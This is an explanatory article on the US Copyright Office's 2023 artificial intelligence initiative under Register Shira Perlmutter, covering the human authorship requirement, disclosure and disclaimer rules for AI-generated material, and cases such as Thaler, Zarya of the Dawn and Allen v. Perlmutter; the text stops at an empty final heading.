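# Shira Perlmutter and the US Copyright Office's 2023 AI Initiative: Registration Guidance, Listening Sessions and Public Inquiry

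## Why the Copyright Office opened an AI initiative in March 2023

The United States Copyright Office, part of the Library of Congress, registers copyright claims and advises the government on copyright law. Its head is the Register of Copyrights. On 16 March 2023 the Office, under Register Shira Perlmutter, opened an initiative on copyright and artificial intelligence. Generative AI systems, which produce text, images, audio or video, usually in response to a typed instruction called a prompt, had come into mass use over the preceding months. The same day, the Office told applicants how to register works containing AI-generated material, meaning material in which an AI system, rather than its user, determined the expressive elements. It held public listening sessions in the spring, and in August it asked for written comments on a much wider set of questions, including the use of copyrighted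 works to train AI systems.

### What the Office does, and what registration gives an owner

The U.S. Copyright Office has overseen registration since 1870 and receives roughly half a million applications a year, according to its *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023). An applicant sends a form, a fee and a copy of the work, and an examiner decides whether the material qualifies for copyright. The Office also advises Congress, other agencies and the federal courts. Its opinion can influence judges, as in a 1978 case in which the federal appeals court in Washington gave "considerable weight" to a Register's decision to refuse a registration.

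Copyright arises without registration, as soon as an author fixes an original work in a tangible form such as a manuscript or a recording. Registration mostly adds the means to enforce it. Under the Copyright Act, the owner of a US work generally needs a registration, or a refusal, before suing for infringement. A registration made within five years of publication counts in court as evidence that the copyright is valid, so the defendant has to rebut it. An owner who registers only after the infringement has begun usually can't recover attorney's fees or statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of actual loss. Without those awards, a lawsuit may not be worth bringing for an illustrator or a novelist whose provable losses are small.

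The two main documents of 2023 are different kinds of legal document. The March guidance is a statement of policy, which explains how an agency applies existing law. An agency can issue one without first inviting comments, and this one took effect the day it appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Applicants who ignored it risked refusal. The August document, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2023), is a notice of inquiry, a published request for facts and views that changes no rule by itself. Responding was voluntary, and the Office wanted the answers to help it judge whether new legislation or regulation was warranted.

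### Shira Perlmutter

Perlmutter has been Register since October 2020, appointed by Carla Hayden, then Librarian of Congress. She had spent most of her career in copyright policy. She taught copyright at the Catholic University of America in the early 1990s and in 1995 became the Office's first associate register for policy and international affairs. She later worked for rights holders, at Time Warner and the International Federation of the Phonographic Industry, the record companies' trade body, and then led copyright policy at the US Patent and Trademark Office.

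Perlmutter had already faced a question close to AI training before the initiative began. US law forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, and every three years the Register recommends exceptions. In the round that ended in October 2021, Perlmutter, as Register, considered text and data mining, the computer analysis of large numbers of works. She concluded that existing case law did not make all such mining fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. The U.S. Copyright Office recounts in the August notice that she still recommended a narrow exemption, because the researchers would look at full works only to verify their results and would not use them for their expression.

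Perlmutter's position is now in dispute. In May 2025 the Trump administration replaced Hayden with Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche as acting Librarian and tried to dismiss Perlmutter. She sued, arguing that Blanche was not validly appointed and so could not remove her. The D.C. Circuit let her stay in office during the case, and on 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court left that ruling in place without reaching the merits, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026). The case has since returned to the D.C. Circuit, where Perlmutter relies on *Trump v. Cook*, the Supreme Court's June decision protecting a Federal Reserve governor, as Robertson (2026) reported in *US copyright chief urges DC Circuit to halt her attempted firing*. The administration contends that *Cook* does not entitle her to stay, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright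 Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*.

### What led to the initiative

The Office had known for decades that computers would complicate the idea of authorship. In 1965 the Register wrote in the annual report that works "written" by computers were raising difficult questions. Barbara Ringer, who then ran the Examining Division and later became Register, refused to rule out registration merely because a computer had played some part. She pointed out that a typewriter is also a machine, and that nobody thinks a typed manuscript loses its copyright. A national commission on new technology endorsed the Office's approach in 1978 but declined to examine the matter in depth because it considered creative AI still too speculative, a position that remained reasonable for forty years.

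Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, then set out to test the human authorship requirement, the rule that US copyright protects only what a human created. In November 2018 he applied to register a picture, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". The application named the "Creativity Machine", an AI system he had built, as the author. Thaler claimed the copyright as the machine's owner, by analogy with the rule that treats an employer as the author of what an employee creates. The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works* (2026) quotes his description of the picture as "autonomously created by a computer algorithm running on a machine".

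The examiner accepted Thaler's description, found no human authorship and refused the claim. Thaler appealed within the Office, and on 14 February 2022 its Review Board, a panel of three that hears administrative appeals, upheld the refusal. The Board reasoned that the statute, court precedents and the Office's own long practice all made human authorship a condition of copyright, and that by Thaler's account no human had contributed anything creative. Thaler sued, naming Perlmutter as head of the Office, and the courts have since sided with her. But because Thaler had disclaimed any creative part in the picture, the Board did not have to decide what happens when a person writes prompts, chooses among the results and edits them, which is how most people came to use these systems.

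On 27 October 2022 Senators Thom Tillis and Chris Coons, both members of the Senate's intellectual property subcommittee, wrote to Perlmutter and to Kathi Vidal, then director of the Patent and Trademark Office. In the letter, published by the Office of Senator Tillis (2022), the senators agreed with both agencies that existing law did not protect AI-generated inventions, but said they were "equally as interested in what the law should be in the future". They asked the agencies to set up a joint national commission on AI by October 2023, with members from government, universities, industry and advocacy groups, and wanted its report by the end of 2024. The commission was to consider changes to existing law and new forms of protection, including *sui generis* rights, which a legislature designs for one kind of subject matter.

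Vidal and Perlmutter replied on 12 December 2022, twelve days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The release had made the subject more concrete since the senators wrote. The reply said the Copyright Office's plans included issuing a notice of inquiry on copyright and AI. When the Office summarised the exchange in August 2023, it described the senators' letter as a request for guidance on what the law around generative AI should be, and did not mention the commission they had asked for. The March plan did not include a commission either. The senators had wanted a panel of outsiders to cover both patents and copyright, but the Office instead undertook its own study of copyright. This was quicker to start and left the Office in charge of framing the questions.

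Artists were also pressing the Office about AI, and on 2 November 2022 two of its senior attorneys took part in an online town hall on the subject organised by the Concept Art Association, an artists' group. Meanwhile, copyright owners were going to court over AI training. Getty Images, the photograph agency, sued Stability AI, alleging that it had trained an image generator on Getty's pictures and that the generator could produce very similar images.

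"Zarya of the Dawn", a graphic novel by Kristina Kashtanova, exposed a practical weakness in registration. Kashtanova wrote the text and made the pictures with Midjourney, an AI service that generates images from prompts. The application of 15 September 2022 did not mention Midjourney, and the Office registered the whole book. After the press reported how Kashtanova had made it, the Office asked for an explanation.

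Robert Kasunic, an associate register, sent the Office's decision to Kashtanova's lawyer on 21 February 2023. The Office accepted Kashtanova as author of the text and of the selection, coordination and arrangement of the words and pictures. It did not accept Kashtanova as author of the individual images, because it held that a person must have sufficient creative control over an AI-generated part of a work to be its author, and that Kashtanova had not had such control over Midjourney's output. It cancelled the certificate and issued a narrower one with the same effective date. On that reasoning, Kashtanova could sue someone who reprinted the book or copied its text, but probably not someone who copied a single unaltered Midjourney image from it.

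The decision gave the Office a way to protect the human part of a mixed work and leave out the rest, but it did not help the Office identify such works. The Office had learned from the news, not from its own application form, that "Zarya of the Dawn" contained AI-generated images, and this was not an isolated case. Six days after Kashtanova applied, Jason Allen applied to register "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", also without disclosing that AI had generated it. According to The Fashion Law, the Office recognised the picture only because it had won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. Ankit Sahni, by contrast, had openly listed an AI painting app as co-author of an image called "Suryast" in December 2021. The Office's March guidance described other applicants who did not disclose AI-generated material but named an AI tool in the title or the acknowledgments. With half a million applications a year,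 examiners could hardly rely on news reports and prize lists to identify which works to query.

### The announcement of 16 March 2023

The guidance came out just over three weeks after the Zarya letter. In the accompanying announcement, *Copyright Office Launches New Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2023), the U.S. Copyright Office called the initiative a direct response to "recent striking advances in generative AI technologies" and their rapidly growing use. It also cited requests from Congress and the public, including creators and users of AI, and the applications its examiners had already received.

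The Office named two questions in particular: the scope of copyright in works that people generate with AI tools, and the use of copyrighted material to train those tools. On outputs, it had claims to accept or refuse and two decisions of its own to build on, so it issued instructions at once. Applicants had to disclose AI-generated content, update pending applications and correct registrations that lacked the disclosure. On training, the Office gave no answer. Whether a company infringes copyright by training on protected works is for the courts to decide or for Congress to settle by statute, and the Office could usefully only gather evidence and advise.

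The rest of the plan was to consult the public, starting with four online listening sessions between 19 April and 31 May on literary works, visual works, audiovisual works, and music and sound recordings. The Office warned that it might not have room for everyone who wanted to speak, but said there would be other chances to contribute. It also promised webinars over the summer and a notice of inquiry later in the year, and opened a web page for announcements and resources.

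### Perlmutter's part and the Office's

The documents suggest that Perlmutter shared this work with others, although the law makes the Register responsible for everything the Office does under the copyright statute. The Review Board decided the Thaler appeal, Kasunic wrote the Zarya letter, and two senior colleagues signed the August notice. Perlmutter signed the March guidance. Its disclosure duty rests on a power that the Copyright Act gives specifically to the Register, to ask applicants for further information bearing on the "existence, ownership, or duration of the copyright".

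The registration guidance is the clearest statement on AI issued under Perlmutter's name in 2023. Its central sentence gives the agency's legal position, that "copyright can protect only material that is the product of human creativity". She explained the motive for the initiative more directly in a February 2024 letter to Congress, *USCO Letter on AI and Copyright Initiative Update*. She wrote that the Office had examined copyright in AI-assisted works before, but the tools had since become more capable and more widely used, which raised new questions about how developers train them and the legal status of their output.

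Perlmutter also spoke more personally about AI in 2024. At a Senate hearing, Coons, by then chair of the subcommittee, asked what about AI kept her up at night, and she answered "the speed at which this is all developing", according to IPWatchdog's *Perlmutter Says Copyright Office Is Still Working to Meet ‘Ambitious Deadline’* (2024). A couple of months earlier, she had told an IPWatchdog conference that she expected the copyright problems to be solved eventually but was "less comfortable about what it means for humankind".

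## How the guidance decides what a human authored

Copyright requires a human author, so under the March 2023 guidance an examiner must ask, for each part of a work, whether a person or a machine determined the expression, meaning the particular words, shapes or sounds rather than the idea behind them. Courts have since confirmed that an author must be human. They have not yet decided how much a person must do to be the author of something an AI system produced, and a case on that question is before a federal court in Colorado.

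### Why an author must be human

The Constitution and the Copyright Act both use "author" without defining it, as Battat notes in *A ‘Slippery Business’* (2026). To interpret the term, the U.S. Copyright Office relied mainly on *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony*, an 1884 Supreme Court case. A company that had copied Napoleon Sarony's photograph of Oscar Wilde argued that the picture was the product of a camera and had no author. The Court upheld the copyright because Sarony had expressed his own conception by posing Wilde, arranging the costume and draperies, and setting the light and shade. It defined an author as the person to whom a work owes its origin, and assumed throughout that an author is human. But no one was claiming copyright for the camera, so the Court did not have to rule on non-human authors.

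Two cases in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, dealt more directly with nonhuman authors. One concerned the Urantia book, whose text supposedly came from celestial beings. The court held that copyright was not meant for the creations of divine beings, but accepted a copyright in the book because people had selected and arranged the revelations. In the other, a macaque named Naruto had taken pictures of itself with a wildlife photographer's unattended camera. The court observed that the Copyright Act gives rights to an author's widow, widower and children, words that imply a human being. Naruto's case is the weaker precedent because the main question was whether a monkey could sue, and the Office acknowledged in a footnote that the court had decided it on other grounds.

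The Office also cited its own manual for examiners, the Compendium. The 1973 edition excluded material that did not owe its origin to "a human agent", such as shapes formed by liquid petroleum. The current edition excludes anything a machine produces randomly or automatically "without any creative input or intervention from a human author". The Office's rule therefore predates generative AI, although its own manuals don't prove the rule correct.

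Thaler's lawsuit over "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" supplied better authority. In August 2023 the federal district court in Washington upheld the Office's refusal, calling human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright". The D.C. Circuit affirmed on 18 March 2025, relying on the Copyright Act as a whole. Under the Act, a copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, an author's family can inherit certain rights, and an application must give the author's nationality or domicile. The court concluded that such provisions make sense only if authors are human. Thaler then asked the Supreme Court, in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, whether AI output could have copyright "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person". On 2 March 2026 the Court declined to hear the case, which left the D.C. Circuit's ruling in place without endorsing it.

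These rulings cover only works for which nobody claims a human contribution. The D.C. Circuit expressly declined to decide how much human direction is enough when a person uses AI as a tool, according to IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026). Because the court based its decision on the statute, it did not need to decide whether the Constitution also requires a human author. That could matter if Congress wanted to protect AI-generated material, since it can amend the Copyright Act but can't override the Constitution.

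### The test from 1965

For works that combine human and machine contributions, the Office used a question that Register Abraham Kaminstein posed in the 1965 annual report. An examiner asks whether the work is basically a human's, "with the computer merely being an assisting instrument", or whether a machine conceived and executed the "traditional elements of authorship". Those elements are literary, artistic or musical expression, along with choices such as selection and arrangement. The Office also drew on the distinction in *Sarony* between mechanical reproduction and an author's own mental conception to which the author gave visible form.

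The Office decides case by case what a human authored, based on how the AI tool works and what the person did with it. In the Office's examples, an artist who edits an image in Photoshop remains the author of the modified image, and a musician can use guitar pedals when making a sound recording. In both cases the person controls the expression. But the Office added in a footnote that it would analyze edits made with Photoshop's AI-powered features like any other AI output. An applicant therefore can't rely on the name of the software, because the examiner has to know which feature the artist used and for what.

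### Why a prompt alone fails

The Office was firmest about material that an AI system generates from a prompt alone. It reasoned that users lack "ultimate creative control" over how such a system interprets a prompt, and compared the prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist. A client can tell a painter what to depict, but the painter decides how to depict it, and so is normally the author. An AI system can't be an author, and the user who prompts it contributes no more than the client does, so nobody owns a copyright in the result.

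The Office's example was a request for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The user can expect a recognisable poem on that subject in roughly that style, but the system determines the rhymes, the words in each line and the structure, which are the parts of a poem that copyright protects. A subject and a style are ideas, which anyone may use. The prompt itself may be creative enough for copyright, but that copyright does not extend to the output.

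Most people do not stop at one prompt, and the Office addressed this in a footnote. A user might tell the system to revise its text to mention a topic or emphasise a point. The Office accepted that such feedback can give the user greater influence, but maintained that the system still determines how to implement each new instruction. The footnote is brief for such a common way of working, and the Colorado case depends on the issue it addresses.

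The Office's view of prompts also depended on its understanding of the generative AI technologies "currently available" in March 2023. It cited little evidence, mainly a Midjourney help page that described prompts as influencing an image and did not suggest that they controlled it. If a later system let users dictate the expression through their prompts, the same legal test could produce the opposite answer.

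### What a person can still claim

The Office recognised two ways for a person to gain protection in a work that contains AI-generated material. One is to select or arrange material creatively, as with the words and pictures in "Zarya of the Dawn". The other is to modify the AI-generated material so much that the changes are original enough for copyright.

Copyright covers only the human contribution. An illustrator who paints new figures into an AI-generated landscape could stop others from copying the figures but could not claim copyright in the landscape. Such partial copyright may protect a heavily reworked picture nearly as well as full copyright would, but it may give a lightly retouched one very little protection.

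### What the Office changed in 2025

The Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*, published in January 2025, kept the main conclusions of the guidance and found no need for new legislation. Like the guidance, it based its conclusion on what the technology can do, finding that prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them authors of the output "given current generally available technology".

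It added a fuller argument, drawing on disputes over who counts as the author when one person instructs another. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce*, a man had given a printer detailed directions for combining a set of maps. The Third Circuit treated him as the author because the printer had only to transcribe what he specified. Someone who delegates the making of a work can thus be its author, provided the remaining task is "rote or mechanical". The Office found that users of current AI systems leave far more than that to the machine.

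The Copyright Office's staff asked Google's Gemini for a photograph of a bespectacled cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper, and added a long list of lighting and camera terms. The picture had the cat and the pipe but lacked the highly detailed wood they had requested. Gemini supplied the cat's breed, colouring and pose, and put the newspaper in a human hand. When the staff ran the same prompt again, they got a very different picture. The test shows that even a long description leaves many details open, though a single prompt on one chatbot can't establish how much control the best tools allowed.

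The Office moved its argument about repeated prompts from a footnote into the main text. The Supreme Court held in *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991) that hard work without originality does not earn a copyright, so the Office reasoned that hours spent rewriting prompts do not in themselves count towards authorship. It compared each new attempt to "re-rolling" the dice, and denied that accepting one of the results makes the user its author. Some commenters pointed to Jackson Pollock, who did not control exactly where the paint landed. The Office replied that Pollock chose the colours, the layers and their placement and applied the paint with his own movements, and that authorship depends on the degree of human control, not on whether the result is predictable.

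The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag disagreed, telling the U.S. Copyright Office that a person should count as the author of an output if their instructions are detailed enough for it to reflect an original conception. The Office accepted that a highly detailed prompt could contain the user's own expression, but objected that the prompt does not control how the system processes that expression. On this view, adding detail doesn't strengthen the user's claim to authorship unless the system reliably follows it.

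The Office was more generous when people supplied more than a description. Kashtanova, who wrote "Zarya of the Dawn", had drawn a masked face with roses growing from it and fed the drawing to an AI system, which produced a photorealistic version. The output kept the outline of the mask, the position of the features and the arrangement of the stems. The Office registered "Rose Enigma" for the human drawing that remained "clearly perceptible" in the output, and Kashtanova disclaimed what the system had added, such as the realistic lips and the lighting. The copyright might also cover how the human and AI-generated elements fit together.

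In December 2023, the Review Board refused to register "Suryast", which Ankit Sahni made by putting a photograph through an AI tool that applied the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The U.S. Copyright Office later distinguished it from "Rose Enigma", saying that the output did not clearly show the original photograph. How much of an original must remain is a matter of degree, and two examples give applicants little guidance.

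The Office also treated editing tools more favourably. Midjourney lets a user select one region of an image and regenerate it from a new prompt, for instance to replace a trail through a meadow with a stream. The Office accepted that such tools can give users control over individual elements, and that the result is copyrightable if the changes are original enough. This narrows the rule on prompts considerably, because the user is still typing prompts. But unlike someone who only writes a prompt for a whole image, the user can keep most of the picture fixed and decide where each change goes.

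Some uses don't need this analysis. A writer who asks an AI system for ideas or an outline, then writes the book without incorporating its output, has the same copyright as any other writer. A film with AI-generated special effects is still copyrightable as a whole, though the effects on their own are not.

### Allen v. Perlmutter

Jason Allen's challenge to the refusal to register "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial" directly tests the rule on prompts. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (January 2026) sets out the facts. Allen said he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney produced a grid of four images each time, and he eventually chose one, generated variations on it and accepted one of those. He then retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. The examiner saw new creative authorship in the edits and was willing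 to consider registering them if Allen disclaimed the underlying Midjourney image. Allen declined, lost two appeals within the Office and sued in September 2024.

In August 2025 he asked the court to rule in his favour without a trial. According to IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025), he argues that copyright requires very little creativity, and that the picture's prize and his hundreds of prompts, aimed at a specific mental image, show he easily met that threshold. He cites *Sarony* to argue that an artist can be an author while using a machine, and adds that photographers keep their copyright when luck plays a part in the result. He also contends that the Office applied the wrong standard by turning a Register's "musings" from 1965 into a legal requirement and policing how artists work.

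The U.S. Copyright Office answered that it objected because much of the picture's creativity was not Allen's, not because the picture lacked creativity, so the state fair prize was irrelevant. It denied that the 1965 test was new law, saying that Kaminstein had only restated the established meaning of authorship in plain terms. It agreed that using a machine does not rule out copyright, but argued that Sarony had arranged what was in front of the camera, whereas Allen had conveyed ideas about genre, tone and style. Photographers also do not own everything in the frame. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television*, the court found that the copyright in a photograph of a father and daughter did not cover their pose, their clothing or the church behind them.

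The Office treated the number of prompts as evidence against Allen. It saw no sign in the record that the first 623 had affected how Midjourney processed the 624th. It said that at each stage Allen could only take the whole image or try again. It pointed to Midjourney's documentation, which warned that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake, and showed twelve very different images from the prompt "celadon owl pitcher".

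Allen has made his case harder to prove by refusing to give the Office his prompts, which he compared to explaining a magic trick. Without them, nobody can compare what he asked for with what he got. In his motion, he also argues that "at least some" of the work reflects his creative decisions, which is consistent with the Office's offer to register part of it. But the missing prompts also weaken the Office's claim that he supplied only ideas. Allen said his prompts covered composition and the use of colour, which are similar to the choices that made Sarony an author. Whether the prompts amounted to more than ideas depends on how specific they were.

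A win for the Office might not settle much about newer tools. In a footnote, the Office set aside models that offer some ability to edit an image step by step in plain English. They were released in early 2025, within months of the January report, so the factual basis for the rule on prompts was already changing.

### How much weight the guidance carries in court

In the guidance, the U.S. Copyright Office noted that courts had credited its expertise on what qualifies for copyright. The Office could rely on that more easily in 2023, before the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). Under *Chevron*, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide the law for themselves, though they may still find an agency's view persuasive.

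The U.S. Copyright Office accepts in *Allen* that the court must interpret the Copyright Act independently, but argues that the standard for authorship is settled and that it only applied that standard to Allen's facts. If so, the court should ask only whether the refusal was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise contrary to law, a review that the appeals court covering Colorado has called "very deferential". The decisions the Office cites for deference to the Register on copyrightability all predate *Loper Bright*. Allen contends that the Office exceeded its authority and set a standard without support in the Constitution. If he is right, the court would have no valid standard to defer to.

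Battat would treat what Allen typed, how far he changed the output and how much control he had as questions of fact, on which courts generally respect the agency's findings. Whether that contribution was enough to make him an author would be a question of law for the judge. This seems closer to current law than the Office's position, because the D.C. Circuit expressly left open in *Thaler* how much a person must contribute to be an author. The court may well defer to the Office on how Midjourney worked in 2022, but the Office will probably have to persuade it that someone who used Midjourney as Allen did was not an author.

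The parties finished briefing early in 2026, and no ruling was known by early December. The Office maintains that even if Allen wins, the court can only send the application back for reconsideration and can't order a registration. Sahni has also sued, filing in California on 8 May 2026 over the refusal to register "Suryast". He alleges that the Office applied a blanket rule instead of examining his facts. IP & Media Law Updates describes his claim as potentially stronger than Allen's because Sahni began with his own photograph.

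## How applicants must disclose and disclaim AI-generated material

Examiners often can't tell from the application and the finished work what an AI system produced. The March 2023 guidance therefore requires applicants to disclose AI-generated material and to disclaim it, which means excluding it from the copyright claim. Applicants can normally do both with one entry on the form.

### The legal basis

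The U.S. Copyright Office asks applicants to disclose AI-generated content and to explain briefly what the human author contributed. This duty is based on section 409(10) of the Copyright Act, which lets the Register ask for further information about the "preparation or identification of the work" or the copyright's existence, ownership or duration. The first category seems to include how someone made the work. AI-generated material is also relevant to whether copyright exists, because it has no human author.

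The U.S. Copyright Office explained the procedure in a webinar on 28 June 2023, transcribed in its *Application Process for Registration of Works with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (2023). Some applicants had asked why the Office suddenly wanted to know about their creative process. Erik Bertin, then deputy director of registration policy, answered that the requirement was not new. Applicants already had to exclude four kinds of material: previously published, previously registered, in the public domain, or owned by someone else. Robert Kasunic, who had signed the "Zarya of the Dawn" decision, told applicants to treat AI-generated content as a fifth category.

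Bertin was right that the form has had spaces for excluded material for decades. But an earlier publication or registration usually leaves a record that others can find, whereas the applicant may be the only one who knows whether a person or an AI system wrote a paragraph.

### Filling in the form

Applicants must use the Standard Application, because the Office's other forms have no fields for excluding material. The shorter Single Application, for example, is only for works whose entire content one individual created. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, inferred that group registration, which covers several works in one filing, was also unavailable. In *Three Takeaways When Registering Your Copyright in an AI-Assisted Work*, the Alliance hoped the Office would become more flexible as more creators adopted AI.

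The applicant first names the human author and describes that person's contribution under "Author Created". The applicant should not list the AI tool or the company behind it as an author merely because the author used the tool. Then, on the "Limitation of the Claim" screen, the applicant enters the AI-generated material under "Material Excluded" and the human contribution under "New Material Included". The system returns an error message if the applicant completes only one of these sections.

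One of the webinar's invented examples was *Rainbow Valley*, a children's chapter book. Caitlyn wrote the text and an AI system generated the illustrations. Her application would look like this:

| Part of the application | What Caitlyn enters |
|---|---|
| Form | Standard Application |
| Author | Her own name |
| Author Created | The "text" box |
| Material Excluded | The "2D artwork" box, or "artwork generated by AI" in the "Other" space |
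| New Material Included | The "text" box |
| Note to Copyright Office | Nothing, unless she wants to add an explanation |
| Copy of the work | The complete book, including the AI illustrations |

The registration would then cover her text but none of the pictures. Caitlyn might be able to claim more, since Kashtanova's revised registration for "Zarya of the Dawn" also covered the selection and arrangement of words and images. If Caitlyn had chosen and placed the illustrations creatively, she could use the guidance's wording to add a claim to the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of text created by the author and artwork generated by artificial intelligence. The webinar did not mention this possibility in her case, so an applicant who copied its answer could leave out something worth protecting.

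An applicant who doesn't know what to enter can state that the work contains AI-generated material. The Office will then contact the applicant and may conclude that nothing needs disclaiming. The Copyright Alliance warned that this correspondence would delay registration. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Annual Report FY 2025* gives some idea of the difference. Fully electronic claims that needed no correspondence took 1.7 months on average, while the average for all claims was 2.5 months by the end of the year.

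### What counts as de minimis

Applicants do not have to disclaim AI-generated material that is de minimis, or too small to matter legally. The March guidance barely explained the term. A footnote cited the Office's existing practice for "brief quotes, short phrases", which suggests that the exception depends mainly on length.

At the webinar, the U.S. Copyright Office offered a more precise test. An applicant must disclose an AI-generated part if it would be creative enough for copyright on its own had a human made it. The Office calls such a part "appreciable." Bertin gave the example of a picture of a car and a deer in a forest. If he had drawn the car and the deer and AI had generated the forest, he would have to disclose the forest. If he had drawn everything and used AI only to sharpen the image or turn the background from green to blue, he would not have to disclose those changes.

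Because this test depends on creativity, the amount of AI processing can be a poor guide to whether an applicant must disclose it. In the Office's examples, the producers of a reality show could use AI to blur faces and license plates throughout an episode without disclosing it. A film editor who cleaned mud off an actress's costume in one frame and had AI repeat the edit in the others didn't have to disclose that either, nor did a record company that used AI to isolate Elvis Presley's voice and convert the recording to stereo. But a children's author who got stuck on his rhymes six or seven times, and let AI supply two lines each time, had to disclaim those lines. A director who used AI for special effects and to recreate the New York skyline also had to disclaim the AI-generated material.

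Copyright requires very little creativity, which normally benefits authors. But this low threshold means that even a modest contribution from an AI system can require disclosure.

AI material that does not appear in the finished work, such as suggestions a novelist used only for brainstorming, needs no disclosure. Kasunic added that names, titles and short phrases are de minimis. He thought a storyline general enough to be only an idea would usually need no disclosure either, though he declined to say where an idea ends and expression begins.

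Kasunic also suggested avoiding the question by registering the human work before adding anything from AI. An author who writes a book in Spanish and has AI translate it into English can register the Spanish text. Anyone who copies the translation without permission also infringes the original, so the author can still sue. The Office would probably refuse an application for the AI translation. This approach suits a finished manuscript or photograph, but it is much less useful for a work that a person and an AI system created together, where no separate human version exists.

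### Correcting an application or a registration

An applicant who did not disclose AI-generated material in a pending application should report the omission to the Copyright Office's Public Information Office. Staff add a note to the file, and the examiner can ask for more details before deciding.

To correct or add to a completed registration, the applicant files a supplementary registration. The applicant describes the human author's original material under "Author Created", disclaims the AI-generated material under "Material Excluded" and completes the field for new material. If enough human authorship remains, the U.S. Copyright Office issues a new certificate with a disclaimer, a new number and a new effective date. The original registration stays on the record, and a court can decide which date applies. That date can determine whether the owner gets statutory damages.

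The Office has been inconsistent about who must disclose AI-generated material. In March 2023 it told everyone who had already applied to check their disclosures and correct any that were inadequate. Three months later, Kasunic said the Office was not requiring disclosure for works submitted before 16 March, and that whether to file a correction was a "judgment call" for the owner. *When Registering Works Incorporating AI-Generated Material, It Pays to Be Truthful*, by the lawyers Chauvet and Mottahed (2025), still described the requirement as retroactive. Correcting the record first is safer for an owner who expects to sue.

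Few owners can have made such corrections. The U.S. Copyright Office issued only 2,151 supplementary registrations of any kind in fiscal 2025, compared with 415,780 registrations in total.

### What happens to applicants who stay silent

If the Office learns that an application left out essential information, it can take steps to cancel the registration. For a work that mixes human and AI-generated material, it may instead add a note clarifying what the registration covers. Kasunic said the Office generally was not reopening old registrations to look for missing disclosures, so it is more likely to act when someone draws its attention to a work, as happened with "Zarya of the Dawn".

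A court can also disregard a registration under section 411(b) of the Copyright Act if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information and the accurate information would have caused the Office to refuse registration. In *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022), the Supreme Court interpreted "knowingly" to require actual knowledge of the inaccuracy or wilful blindness to it, so an honest mistake about the law excuses an applicant just as a mistake about the facts does.

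Kasunic therefore thought that courts were unlikely to penalise omissions from before 16 March 2023, when the Office first announced the disclosure procedure. The Copyright Alliance went further and assured creators that a mistake on the form would not invalidate their registration. That assurance is too strong for a publisher or lawyer who has read the guidance and still leaves the field blank.

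On the second condition, judges must ask the Register whether the correct information would have led to a refusal. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Jon Havrilesko v Petry Home Builders LLC* (2026), an April reply to a federal court in Illinois, concerned building plans that allegedly incorporated someone else's earlier material. The Office said it would not have registered the claims as filed, and would first have asked Havrilesko to exclude what he did not own. It would still accept supplementary registrations from him. The case did not involve AI, but the Office puts AI-generated material in the same category as material owned by others, and would presumably give a similar answer about undisclosed AI images. Most disputes would then depend on what the applicant knew.

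Kasunic said the usual presumption that a registered copyright is valid would not extend to AI-generated material that the applicant had failed to disclose. Even if the registration survived, a defendant who had copied only that material could argue that nobody owned it.

### Objections to the system

The webinar drew more than 1,500 people and almost 180 questions. One participant wanted a "very firm delineation" of how much AI-generated material was appreciable. Kasunic replied that the Office could not set a number of words, pixels or musical notes, because its policy had to work for every type of copyrightable work, and pointed out that the test was the ordinary one for copyrightability. His answer is fair in law, but it means a novelist must make a judgement on which even examiners and courts can disagree.

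The U.S. Copyright Office acknowledged in its August 2023 notice that it had received questions about how to apply the threshold. It was separately updating its registration guidance and promised applicants further help "in the coming months". The update was still only planned almost three years later, when Perlmutter (2026), in *Testimony of Shira Perlmutter*, told a Senate subcommittee on 12 May that the Office would provide more guidance on disclaimers later in the year, including a supplement to the March 2023 document.

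No guidance on how applicants must disclose and disclaim AI-generated material was known by early December. The U.S. Copyright Office's *eCO Updates Effective January 5* (2026), a notice of 1 December, dealt with old draft applications and file formats. The five notices before it, going back to 27 October, announced no AI registration guidance either.

Applicants also have to separate their own work from AI-generated material, which the Copyright Alliance called "tricky". One example in the webinar was a novel made up of messages between a person and an AI system. The author, Garrett, wrote the human's side and generated the AI's side, then revised some of the generated passages. He could claim his own text and his revisions but had to disclaim the unrevised AI text.

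The Office responded by asking for very little detail. Garrett could write "some text generated by AI" without marking the passages, and the Office did not want a spreadsheet of every use. This makes the form easy to complete, but someone who wants to reuse a page of Garrett's novel can't tell from the registration whether he wrote it. Bertin accepted this, describing the disclaimer as a flag on the record and leaving the courts, the public and the owner to decide what to do with it. If Garrett sued, he might have to work out years later which sentences he wrote, so he would be wise to keep his drafts.

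A more serious weakness is that the Office depends largely on what applicants report. Kasunic acknowledged that the Office had taken the original "Zarya of the Dawn" application at face value. An applicant who conceals AI-generated material may receive a broader registration than one who discloses it, and may never face a challenge. The penalties matter mainly to owners who expect to go to court, and even then an opponent has to discover the omission and prove it was deliberate.

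### What the registration figures show

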